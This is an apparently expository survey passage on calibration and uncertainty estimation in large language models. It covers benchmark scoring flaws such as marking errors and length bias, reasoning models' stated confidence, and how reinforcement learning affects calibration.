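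The same difficulty affects comparisons that use token probabilities. An instruct model is trained on a particular chat format, while a base model usually needs solved examples in its prompt. Using the same prompt for both puts one of them at a disadvantage, but using different prompts changes both the model and the prompt.

The prompt can affect calibration as much as instruction tuning or human feedback does. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) varied the number of solved examples in the prompt for several 7-billion-parameter models. On one dataset, the ECE of a model trained on Alpaca fell from 0.139 with no examples to 0.020 with four. On another, it rose from 0.016 with none to 0.127 with eight. A study that used only one of these prompts could find that instruction tuning had left the model well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on the prompt.

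Accuracy can change too. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the early improvement on MMLU after OpenAssistant training came from the model following instructions better. If so, calibration improved because the model understood the task better, and a base model given a clearer prompt might have improved as much.

Few laboratories publish a model from every stage of training. OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's training method or data. Xiao and colleagues left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because they couldn't place the released versions clearly among the three stages. It was also fairly well calibrated in their tests, and they deliberately chose four models that weren't. That choice makes sense for testing ways to fix poor calibration, but it means their results can't support their claim that poor calibration is universal after preference training.

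Xiao and colleagues could compare the base, supervised and DPO versions of Tülu 3, which is not possible for most models. But each training stage changes the data, the loss and the learning rate together. To find out whether the reward itself damages calibration, an experimenter would have to train copies of one model on the same prompts and responses, some with log loss and others with a reward, and stop them at the same distance from the original model.

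## Benchmarks of many methods and the flaws found in their scoring

Researchers who introduce an uncertainty method usually compare it with a few rivals, on models and questions they choose themselves. A benchmark removes much of that choice by running many methods on the same models and tasks, so differences in the results should come from the methods. This works only if the way answers are marked right or wrong doesn't favour some methods over others, and several papers since 2025 show that it often does.

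### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) lists 29 methods. The benchmark builds on *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a program that collects such methods. Most of the 29 use token probabilities, compare sampled answers or ask the model about its own answer. A few measure how far the model's internal representation of a text lies from those of training examples.

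The tasks were CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU, GSM8K, news summaries (XSum), and translation into English from French and German. Methods that need token probabilities ran on two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. Methods that need only text ran on the instruct versions of these models and on GPT-4o mini.

MMLU and GSM8K have exact answers. For CoQA and TriviaQA, Vashurin and colleagues used AlignScore, a network that rates how well one text supports another. For translation, they used both AlignScore and COMET, a network that rates translations.

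Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The software discards outputs one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average quality of those that remain. This gives a curve, and PRR compares the area under it with the areas for random and perfect rankings:

PRR = (area for the method − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

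Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, and a method ranks them from most to least uncertain as wrong, right, wrong, right. As the software discards the answers one at a time in that order, the share of right answers among those left goes from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, which averages 0.79, and random order gives 0.5 on average. PRR divides the method's gain over random order by the perfect ranking's gain, which gives 0.17 / 0.29, or 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75.

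A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Unlike AUROC, PRR works with graded quality, so it needs no threshold for counting a translation as correct. But both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so neither measures calibration.

### Which methods led

The table gives the PRR of seven methods on Mistral 7B. The degree measure, which rates each answer by its similarity to the other samples, uses an entailment network here.

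| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | XSum (AlignScore) | German (COMET) | German (AlignScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
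| SAR | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Degree measure | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| P(True) | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Sequence likelihood, which needs only one answer from the model, matched the sampling methods on question answering. Averaged over the four question-answering tasks, it had a PRR of 0.48, the same as SAR, while semantic entropy had 0.43. On Stable LM, sequence likelihood had 0.43, SAR 0.41 and semantic entropy 0.35. Its advantage was clearest on MMLU, where each answer is a single letter and sampling adds little to the probabilities the model has already computed.

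Sampling was better for summaries, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the base models wrote such poor ones. The average AlignScore was 0.07 for Mistral's summaries and 0.03 for Stable LM's, so the methods were mostly ranking bad summaries.

Vashurin and colleagues also grouped outputs by length. Sequence likelihood had a PRR of 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters but 0.26 for those over 210 characters, while the degree measure had a PRR of about 0.63 for both. They conclude that single-answer scores are suited to short outputs and sampling-based scores to long ones.

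Part of this difference probably comes from pooling the tasks. The degree measure had a PRR of 0.78 on the pooled outputs of 139 to 210 characters, but only 0.21 to 0.34 on each long-output task separately. The average AlignScore was above 0.8 for translations and below 0.1 for summaries, so a score that only distinguished summaries from translations would do very well in the pooled comparison.

For translation, the best method depended on the quality measure. With COMET, mean token entropy led on Mistral and SAR was best or tied for best on Stable LM. With AlignScore, methods that compare samples with an entailment network did best on both models. AlignScore's training data include entailment examples, so some of that lead may come from AlignScore and the entailment network making errors on the same sentences.

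P(True) was nearly useless on these base models, which Vashurin and colleagues attribute to the models' small size. Stated confidence, which they tested only on the instruct models, did better. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU, its best version had a PRR of 0.44, compared with 0.32 for the best sampling method. On TriviaQA, sampling did better, with 0.60 compared with 0.55 for stated confidence.

In a separate test, models wrote biographies, which GPT-4 split into claims and checked. Claim-conditioned probability had the highest AUROC in four of the five model-language combinations and tied with P(True) in the fifth. For Mistral in English, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence likelihood. Fadeeva, who proposed this method, also co-wrote the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

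### What random marking errors do

Few researchers check whether their automatic marking is accurate. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Six used human labels, and the other 61 marked answers automatically. Only 14 of those 61 compared the automatic marks with human judgements.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect of such errors on AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

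measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers marked right that are right, and b is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. If both are 0.9, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Random marking errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but keep the methods in the same order if a + b is more than 1 and there are enough answers.

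The damage also depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose a judge gets a random 10% of its marks wrong. If half the answers are right, a and b are both 0.9. If 90% are right, half of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and an AUROC of 0.80 falls to about 0.65. Comparing the AUROCs of an accurate model and a less accurate one can therefore be misleading, even with the same judge.

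Errors in judging answers can distort measured calibration. If a judge rejects one right answer in ten and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is 80% confident and 80% right will appear to be 72% right, and therefore overconfident by 8 percentage points.

### When length affects both the score and the marking

The ranking of the methods can change if marking errors are related to the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues show that this happens when both depend on the length of the answer.

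Sequence likelihood and ROUGE-L F1, a common measure of word overlap, both fall as an answer gets longer. ROUGE-L F1 uses the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores only 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the longer answer counts as wrong.

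Suppose a model answers 50 questions with a name and 50 with a long sentence, and gets 35 right in each group. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so using it as an uncertainty score gives a true AUROC of 0.50. But ROUGE-L F1 marks all 50 sentences wrong, along with the 15 wrong names. Each of the 35 right names is shorter than the 50 sentences and ties with the 15 wrong names, so the measured AUROC is (50 + 7.5) / 65, or 0.88.

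A second method ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 both within and across the two groups. Its scores can't separate the 35 right names from the 35 right sentences that ROUGE-L rejected, so its measured AUROC is (30 × 0.80 + 35 × 0.50) / 65, or 0.64, which is far below the useless method's.

To see whether real comparisons suffer from this, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four instruct models of about 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. The researchers marked the answers with seven correctness measures and compared the marks with human labels for 450 answers, each labeled by four annotators.

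Two model-based measures, AlignScore and a prompted Qwen2.5-72B, agreed best with human judgments. ROUGE-L recall came next, because extra words don't lower it. Most other measures of word overlap or text similarity agreed poorly. Some showed no agreement when the threshold was badly chosen, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length as an uncertainty score. It was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap or text similarity, but came last under the model judges. The relative performance of sequence likelihood, perplexity and trained classifiers also changed greatly depending on how answers were marked. Santilli and colleagues suspect that length bias inflated sequence likelihood's high ranking in *LM-Polygraph*.

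They recommend model judges but don't consider them neutral. If the same model judges the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its mistakes may affect both. A judge that prefers a certain writing style could favour stated confidence, if models write in that style when they state high confidence. ROUGE-L recall has a different weakness, because it gives full marks to an answer that lists several candidates if one of them is right.

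### Choosing the marking that suits a method

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measures how much a researcher could raise a method's apparent rank by choosing the correctness measure. The table shows how often each method ranked in the top three of fourteen on the question-answering tests. The first column uses the average over several model judges, and the second uses whichever measure favors the method most.

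| Method | Average of model judges | Most favourable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| G-NLL (likelihood of the greedy answer) | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 19% |

Depending on the measure, G-NLL ranged from well behind length-normalised semantic entropy to slightly ahead of it. Answer length did surprisingly well even with the model judges, contrary to the result of Santilli and colleagues. Either length carried some real information about errors on these tests, or it still biased the judges. Human labels could distinguish these explanations.

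Relying on a single model judge also adds noise, because verdicts can change with the prompt, the judge or the sample drawn. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance was as high as 0.04, enough to hide many of the differences that papers report. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten helped little. The proposed procedure calculates a separate AUROC from each judge's labels and averages the results. This reduces the noise from disagreement between judges but can't remove errors they all make.

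Another solution is to use tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as code with unit tests or text that must meet stated constraints. On the constrained text, most model judges did not rank the methods as the program did, and only the largest judges with an adapted prompt came close. This is partly because two texts can meet the same constraints and have different meanings, so comparing an answer with a reference doesn't help.

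The experiments also included unfamiliar questions and passages with their words shuffled, on the assumption that a model should be less certain about them. The paper combines all the results using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten times out of eleven. One method beats another when it scores better for a given model and dataset. No method was best at everything, and simple methods were often competitive outside question answering. Elo ratings ignore the size of each win, so a method that always wins by a negligible margin can get a high rating.

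### How much the best method can lose

Ilia and Aziz compared automated marking with human labels for seven uncertainty methods. Four instruct models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave greedy answers to 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA. Ilia and Aziz split the AmbigQA questions evenly into ambiguous and unambiguous sets, which gave 12 combinations of model and question set. They grouped the automated judges by how closely their labels matched the human labels.

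With good judges, the method that was best according to human labels averaged a rank of 1.7 over the 12 combinations. With bad judges, such as exact matching, it averaged 4.4, slightly worse than the 4.0 expected from random ranking.

The loss depended heavily on which method was best. In three combinations, the best method was sequence likelihood, with or without length normalisation, and its average rank under bad judges was still 1.6. In the other nine, the best method was stated confidence, P(True) or agreement between samples, and the average rank was 5.3. This fits the argument about length, since exact matching also rejects right answers that contain extra words. But length may not be the full explanation, because the best method in two of the three combinations was the length-normalised version.

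Ilia and Aziz conclude that marking errors distort the scores of the most informative methods most. Even random errors would cause some of this distortion. The formula for random errors lowers an AUROC of 0.80 more than one of 0.60 because it shrinks the distance from 0.5. A method in first place also can't move up, so noise in the ranking can only lower it. With 100 answers per combination, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.05, so the human labels may not always identify the best method either. The difference between the likelihoods and the other methods is stronger evidence of bias than the general decline.

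### Rewording the prompt and the answer

Even accurate marking doesn't show whether a method's confidence would change if the prompt or answer were worded differently. To test the effect of prompt wording, Xia and colleagues wrote ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", while keeping the question the same. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a method's confidence over the versions that produced equivalent answers. They also sampled ten answers to one prompt. Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence over answers with the same meaning, and sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

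The table gives the averages over eleven models on SciQ. SAPLMA is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of its answer.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Sequence likelihood with Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
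| P(IK) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

The robustness values are less reassuring than they look because they depend on the scale of the scores. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so robustness can't fall below 0.5, and a method that always reports 90% gets a perfect 1. Platt scaling, which only rescales the likelihood, raised robustness from 0.94 to 0.99 and cut sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04 without changing the AUROC. It narrowed the range of the scores, which reduces differences due to both wording and meaning. Dividing the variation between prompts by the variation between questions would give a fairer measure.

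P(IK) is computed from the question alone, so its sensitivity to the meaning of the answer has to be zero. Stated confidence could respond to that meaning but hardly did.

The prompt test was also mild, because it changed only the instructions and left out versions that led to a different answer. A confidence estimate that passes it may still be unreliable when a user rephrases the question. Xia and colleagues excluded methods based on agreement between samples, so their results don't show how well those methods handle rewording.

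### Which earlier rankings hold up

The scoring problems affect some results in earlier sections more than others. Kuhn and colleagues and Duan and colleagues marked free-form answers by word overlap, so their exact AUROCs deserve little weight. The advantage of semantic entropy over predictive entropy is better supported, because Farquhar and colleagues found it with model judges and Vashurin and colleagues found a smaller one with AlignScore. In the latter study, the average PRR for Mistral on question-answering tasks was 0.43 with semantic entropy and 0.40 with predictive entropy.

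But predictive entropy is a weak baseline. When scored against Ilia and Aziz's human labels, it was the worst of the seven methods in 9 of the 12 combinations.

The finding that sequence likelihood performs well on short answers also partly holds up. On MMLU, bias in marking free-form text can't explain the result, because the answers are letters. On trivia, sequence likelihood was close to the sampling methods even under AlignScore, which showed little dependence on length. The evidence that G-NLL is better than the sampling methods is much weaker. With short answers and a model judge, its average lead was only about 0.01. *Addressing Pitfalls* shares three of its four authors with the paper that proposed G-NLL, yet under its model judges, length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three more often than G-NLL.

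Weighting tokens by relevance has little support in any of these comparisons. In the benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues, it averaged PRRs of 0.40 and 0.42 on question answering for the two base models, compared with 0.41 and 0.43 for ordinary perplexity. *Addressing Pitfalls* found the weighting counterproductive in most settings. SAR did well in the benchmark, but that fits the earlier finding that its strength comes from comparing several answers.

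The evidence on length normalisation still conflicts. *Addressing Pitfalls* calls it harmful in almost every setting except the shuffled passages, but the paper's own results show that normalisation helped semantic entropy on question answering.

### How to run a sound comparison

Tasks with exact marking are the safest for comparing methods. For free-form answers, researchers should have people label a random sample from every model and dataset, then check whether the automatic judge's labels match the human ones and whether both sets of labels lead to the same ranking of uncertainty methods. Ilia and Aziz found that agreement on the labels only roughly predicts agreement on the ranking. Using several judges from different model families, none of them the model under test, would reduce noise and the risk of shared errors.

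Every comparison should include the likelihood of the greedy answer and the length of the answer as baselines. If length does well, researchers need human labels to tell whether it really predicts errors. Researchers should report results separately for each task, because pooling tasks can reward a method for recognising the task. They should compute confidence intervals by resampling the questions and comparing the methods on the same resampled sets, since a lead of 0.01 may disappear with a different hundred questions.

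Researchers studying calibration must also check that, at each level of confidence, the judge accepts about as many wrong answers as it rejects right ones. An excess of either error shifts the measured accuracy and looks exactly like miscalibration. When researchers compare two models, they need to check this for each one, because a judge that rejects long answers will make the more verbose model look more overconfident.

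## Comparisons with reasoning models

Papers on reasoning models use the older results as a baseline, but they don't all choose the same one. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They say GPT-4 was better calibrated than any of these before it was trained on human feedback. They give its ECE as 0.7, evidently a mistake for the 0.007 that OpenAI reported.

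Even with the right number, this comparison involves several differences besides reasoning training. GPT-4's figure was for a base model and was calculated from the probabilities it gave to option letters on part of MMLU. The reasoning models had also been through preference training or something like it, stated their confidence as a percentage, and answered questions from five datasets, some much harder. Any of these differences could account for a higher ECE.

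Two other studies use instruct models as the baseline. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with instruct models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models' stated confidence was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Zeng and colleagues also found better calibration on reasoning tasks but got mixed results on factual questions. Since many instruct models are overconfident, doing better than one doesn't show that a reasoning model is as well calibrated as a base model. Neither study makes that comparison, because base models don't reliably state a confidence.

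Developers also do not always start from the instruct model. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 base model on 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were long chains of reasoning from an early version of R1. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was fine-tuned from the same base model, so comparing it with the distilled model shows how two kinds of fine-tuning differ. Comparing the distilled model with Skywork-OR1-32B is cleaner, because Skywork applied reinforcement learning directly to the distilled model.

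### How accuracy drives ECE

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its mean confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on mean confidence. The last column of the table gives this sum for the stated confidences that Zeng and colleagues collected.

| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.85 |
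| AIME: R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.657 | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.90 |
| AIME: Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.513 | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.70 |
| AIME: DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | 0.230 | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.80 |
| AIME: DeepSeek-R1 | 0.680 | 0.136 | 0.942 | 0.82 |
| GPQA-Diamond: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.603 | 0.81 |
| GPQA-Diamond: R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.626 | 0.217 | 0.798 | 0.84 |
| GPQA-Diamond: Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.636 | 0.174 | 0.790 | 0.81 |
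| GPQA-Diamond: DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | 0.485 | 0.354 | 0.719 | 0.84 |
| GPQA-Diamond: DeepSeek-R1 | 0.687 | 0.082 | 0.793 | 0.77 |

On the AIME, the distilled model's ECE was 0.51 lower than the instruct model's, and its accuracy was 0.56 higher. If both models were overconfident throughout, the distilled model's mean confidence was also about 0.05 higher. It was better calibrated because it solved more problems, which brought its accuracy closer to its confidence of around 0.9.

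Reinforcement learning had a different effect. On AIME, Skywork's model had a lower ECE than the distilled model it came from despite getting fewer problems right, so accuracy can't explain the improvement. Its mean confidence can't have been above 0.70. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 was both 20 points more accurate than V3 and seemingly about 7 points less confident.

Accuracy has the same effect when one model is evaluated on several tests. If a model always states 90% confidence, its ECE is 0.9 minus its accuracy on any test where it gets less than 90% right, so ECE and accuracy have a correlation of exactly −1 across such tests. Mei and colleagues found a correlation of −1 for Gemini over their five datasets and nearly −1 for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, so its confidence seems to have varied more with question difficulty. Five points are very few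 for a correlation, but the pattern fits the models' tendency to state confidences above 85%.

AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, isn't affected by such shifts. It also rose, from 0.695 for the instruct model to 0.813 for the distilled one on the AIME. The 0.695 is based on only about 29 right answers, from five attempts at each of 60 problems. Its standard error would be about 0.06 even if the attempts at each problem were independent, which they aren't. The rise on GPQA-Diamond, from 0.603 to 0.798, is more certain. On SuperGPQA, the largest of the reasoning tests with 1,500 questions, AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.644 to 0.659 for the Qwen pair and from 0.645 to 0.657 for the DeepSeek pair.

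The measured advantage of distillation also depends on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues asked for the confidence in a second turn, after the model had answered, the instruct model's ECE on the AIME dropped from 0.752 to 0.289, while the distilled model's dropped from 0.240 to 0.193. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from 0.512 to 0.096, about a fifth of its original size.

### Stated confidence at similar accuracy

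Yoon and colleagues addressed the accuracy problem by including TriviaQA and NonambigQA, two sets of factual questions on which reasoning helps little. NonambigQA consists of unambiguous questions from Google searches. Each model had to reason about the question, then about its own confidence, and then choose one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Three of the reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence unprompted, so the software inserted a sentence that made them start. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

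| Model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.718 / 0.129 / 0.769 | 0.517 / 0.297 / 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.727 / 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.491 / 0.195 / 0.749 |
| GLM-4-32B (instruct) | 0.814 / 0.084 / 0.675 | 0.640 / 0.246 / 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1-32B (reasoning) | 0.824 / 0.029 / 0.777 | 0.570 / 0.209 / 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B (instruct) | 0.715 / 0.130 / 0.749 | 0.511 / 0.302 / 0.721 |
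| EXAONE-Deep-32B (reasoning) | 0.687 / 0.104 / 0.763 | 0.452 / 0.288 / 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models in the table were less accurate than their instruct counterparts but had a lower ECE, so their confidence must have changed too. If the Qwen models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence was about 0.81 for the instruct model and 0.69 for the distilled one. These results are the best evidence that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than instruct models.

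The count of 33 out of 36 needs a small correction. In both of Yoon and colleagues' main tables, the results for QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, are identical in every digit to those for Qwen3 in its thinking mode. Someone probably copied one row over the other. Leaving out one of the two models gives 27 wins in 30, which changes little. The error matters more for the comparison between Qwen3 with and without long reasoning, which would otherwise be the cleanest test in the study because both modes use the same weights.

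The three exceptions all concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues found that the instruct models tended to state 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one. A free-form question would not give this hint, because it has no options to check an answer against. The two confidence levels were enough to rank answers well, although both were far too high.

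It's less clear that reasoning *training* is responsible. Yoon and colleagues gave the instruct models three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning, including its second thoughts and changes of direction, and asked them to reason in the same way. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715, though its weights hadn't changed. The Qwen instruct model improved much less, with its ECE falling from 0.309 to 0.269. At least some instruct models can get much of the benefit from the right kind of written reasoning.

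They also edited R1-Distill's reasoning and asked it for a new answer and confidence. Cutting the part where it assessed its own confidence made little difference. When GPT-4.1 deleted the passages that explored alternatives or backtracked, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.341 on NonambigQA. Some of this rise is unsurprising, since removing the doubts from a text makes any answer look safer. But AUROC also fell, from 0.782 to 0.734 on TriviaQA, so the deleted passages held some information about which answers were wrong. Removing only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but also raised AUROC to 0.837, because the model then gave almost no confidence levels except 95% and 65%, and most of the 95% answers were right. The two measures therefore support opposite conclusions about the effect of removing these phrases.

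### Factual questions and refusals

Zeng and colleagues' results on factual questions look quite different. On SimpleQA, ECE was 0.623 for the 32-billion-parameter instruct model, 0.702 for the distilled model and 0.624 for Skywork's model. At 14 billion parameters, distillation raised ECE from 0.625 to 0.719, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 0.705. The pattern was the same on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts that includes some false premises. Only DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better calibrated than its instruct counterpart, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515 on SimpleQA.

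These models could also decline to answer, and the numbers that did so differ enormously. Over both datasets, the models left this many questions unattempted:

| Size | Instruct | Distilled | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

Zeng and colleagues calculate ECE from attempted questions only, so an instruct model that declines its hardest questions is scored on an easier set than a reasoning model that guesses at all of them. To correct for this, they also compared the models on questions that both attempted. The 32-billion-parameter instruct model and the distilled model were almost equally accurate on these, at 17.4% and 17.5%, with ECEs of 0.591 and 0.640 respectively. The distilled model was still worse calibrated, though by less than in the uncorrected figures for SimpleQA.

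The distilled model was right on 3.7% of the questions that only it attempted, with an ECE of 0.717. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 75% on these questions and 82% on those the instruct model also attempted. So its confidence was slightly lower on the questions that the instruct model didn't attempt, but it should have been much lower.

The usual ECE calculation leaves out refusals, even though refusing is a way of expressing low confidence. Suppose a model declines half its questions and has an ECE of 0.60 on the rest. If each refusal counts as an answer with 0% confidence, and 3.7% of the withheld answers would have been right, its ECE over all the questions is about 0.32. By that measure, the instruct models would be much better calibrated than the small reasoning models. However, reasoning models don't always refuse less often. Zeng and colleagues mention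 that Wei and others, who introduced SimpleQA in 2024, found that OpenAI's o1 declined more questions than the instruct model GPT-4o.

### Longer reasoning

Several experiments test whether a model that reasons for longer is better calibrated, but they vary the length in different ways. Yoon and colleagues cut finished chains of thought at every tenth of their length and made the model answer and state its confidence from each cut. On TriviaQA and NonambigQA, the reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily over the course of the chain, while accuracy changed little. The instruct models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning at all. When the researchers added "Wait," to make reasoning models continue past the point where they would have stopped, calibration didn't reliably improve further.

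Mei and colleagues instead set the amount of reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini to low, medium or high in advance. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence must have risen by about 5 points, so ECE fell only because accuracy rose more. On SimpleQA, where more reasoning added little accuracy, ECE rose.

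Another test used questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. ECE on a set of wrong answers equals the mean confidence, and it was 7 points higher at the high setting than at the low one for o3-mini, and 2 points higher for Claude. The set included only questions where more reasoning didn't help, so any rise in confidence counted as worse calibration. A fair comparison would also include questions that the model got right only after reasoning longer, where higher confidence is appropriate. Together with the SimpleQA result, though, these figures suggest that extra reasoning makes models more confident whether or not it makes them more accurate.

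Having a model review its reasoning can sometimes reduce this overconfidence. Mei and colleagues gave a finished chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model, told it to look for flaws, and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. This made DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini less overconfident, most of all on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. With a neutral prompt that didn't mention flaws, average ECE got slightly worse.

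Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning chains on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower confidence. Models write more on harder questions, so this mainly shows that stated confidence follows difficulty to some degree. It isn't evidence that writing less would have made the answers better.

### Token probabilities after reinforcement learning

All these results concern stated confidence. Token probabilities are closer to what the theory of pre-training is about, and there is a simple reason to expect rewards for correct answers to spoil them. Suppose that on a group of questions a model can't tell apart, its preferred answer is right 60% of the time and the only alternative is right 40% of the time. If the model gives the preferred answer with probability q, its average reward is

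0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose a model's preferred answer is right on 60% of questions, and the model gives that answer with probability q. Expected reward rises until q reaches 1, but log loss on the same questions is lowest at q = 0.6. A model trained on reward alone should therefore end up 100% confident in these answers.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a broader version of this argument. In line with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, they expect supervised fine-tuning to preserve calibration and argue that reinforcement learning and DPO damage it by sharpening the model's probabilities. They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while DPO and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement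 learning, made its confidence less reliable.

The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, and included questions about whether an answer was correct. Recalibration methods need this kind of data, marked answers from the test's own tasks, so the result shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration on familiar tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether ordinary instruction tuning preserves calibration. GLM-4, a 9-billion-parameter model they tested without any repair, also fits the theory badly. Its ECEs were between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks, while those of the other four models were mostly above 0.1. Xie, Liu and Yao remark that nearly all modern models finish with reinforcement learning, and if GLM-4 did too, the damage to calibration isn't inevitable.

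In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B as they trained it on maths problems with GRPO. This method samples a group of solutions to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They call the starting model the base model, but it was an instruct model running without its long reasoning mode. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 over about 120 training steps. The table gives averages over five maths tests, before and after training.

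| Confidence from | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.490 → 0.604 | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 0.464 → 0.574 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

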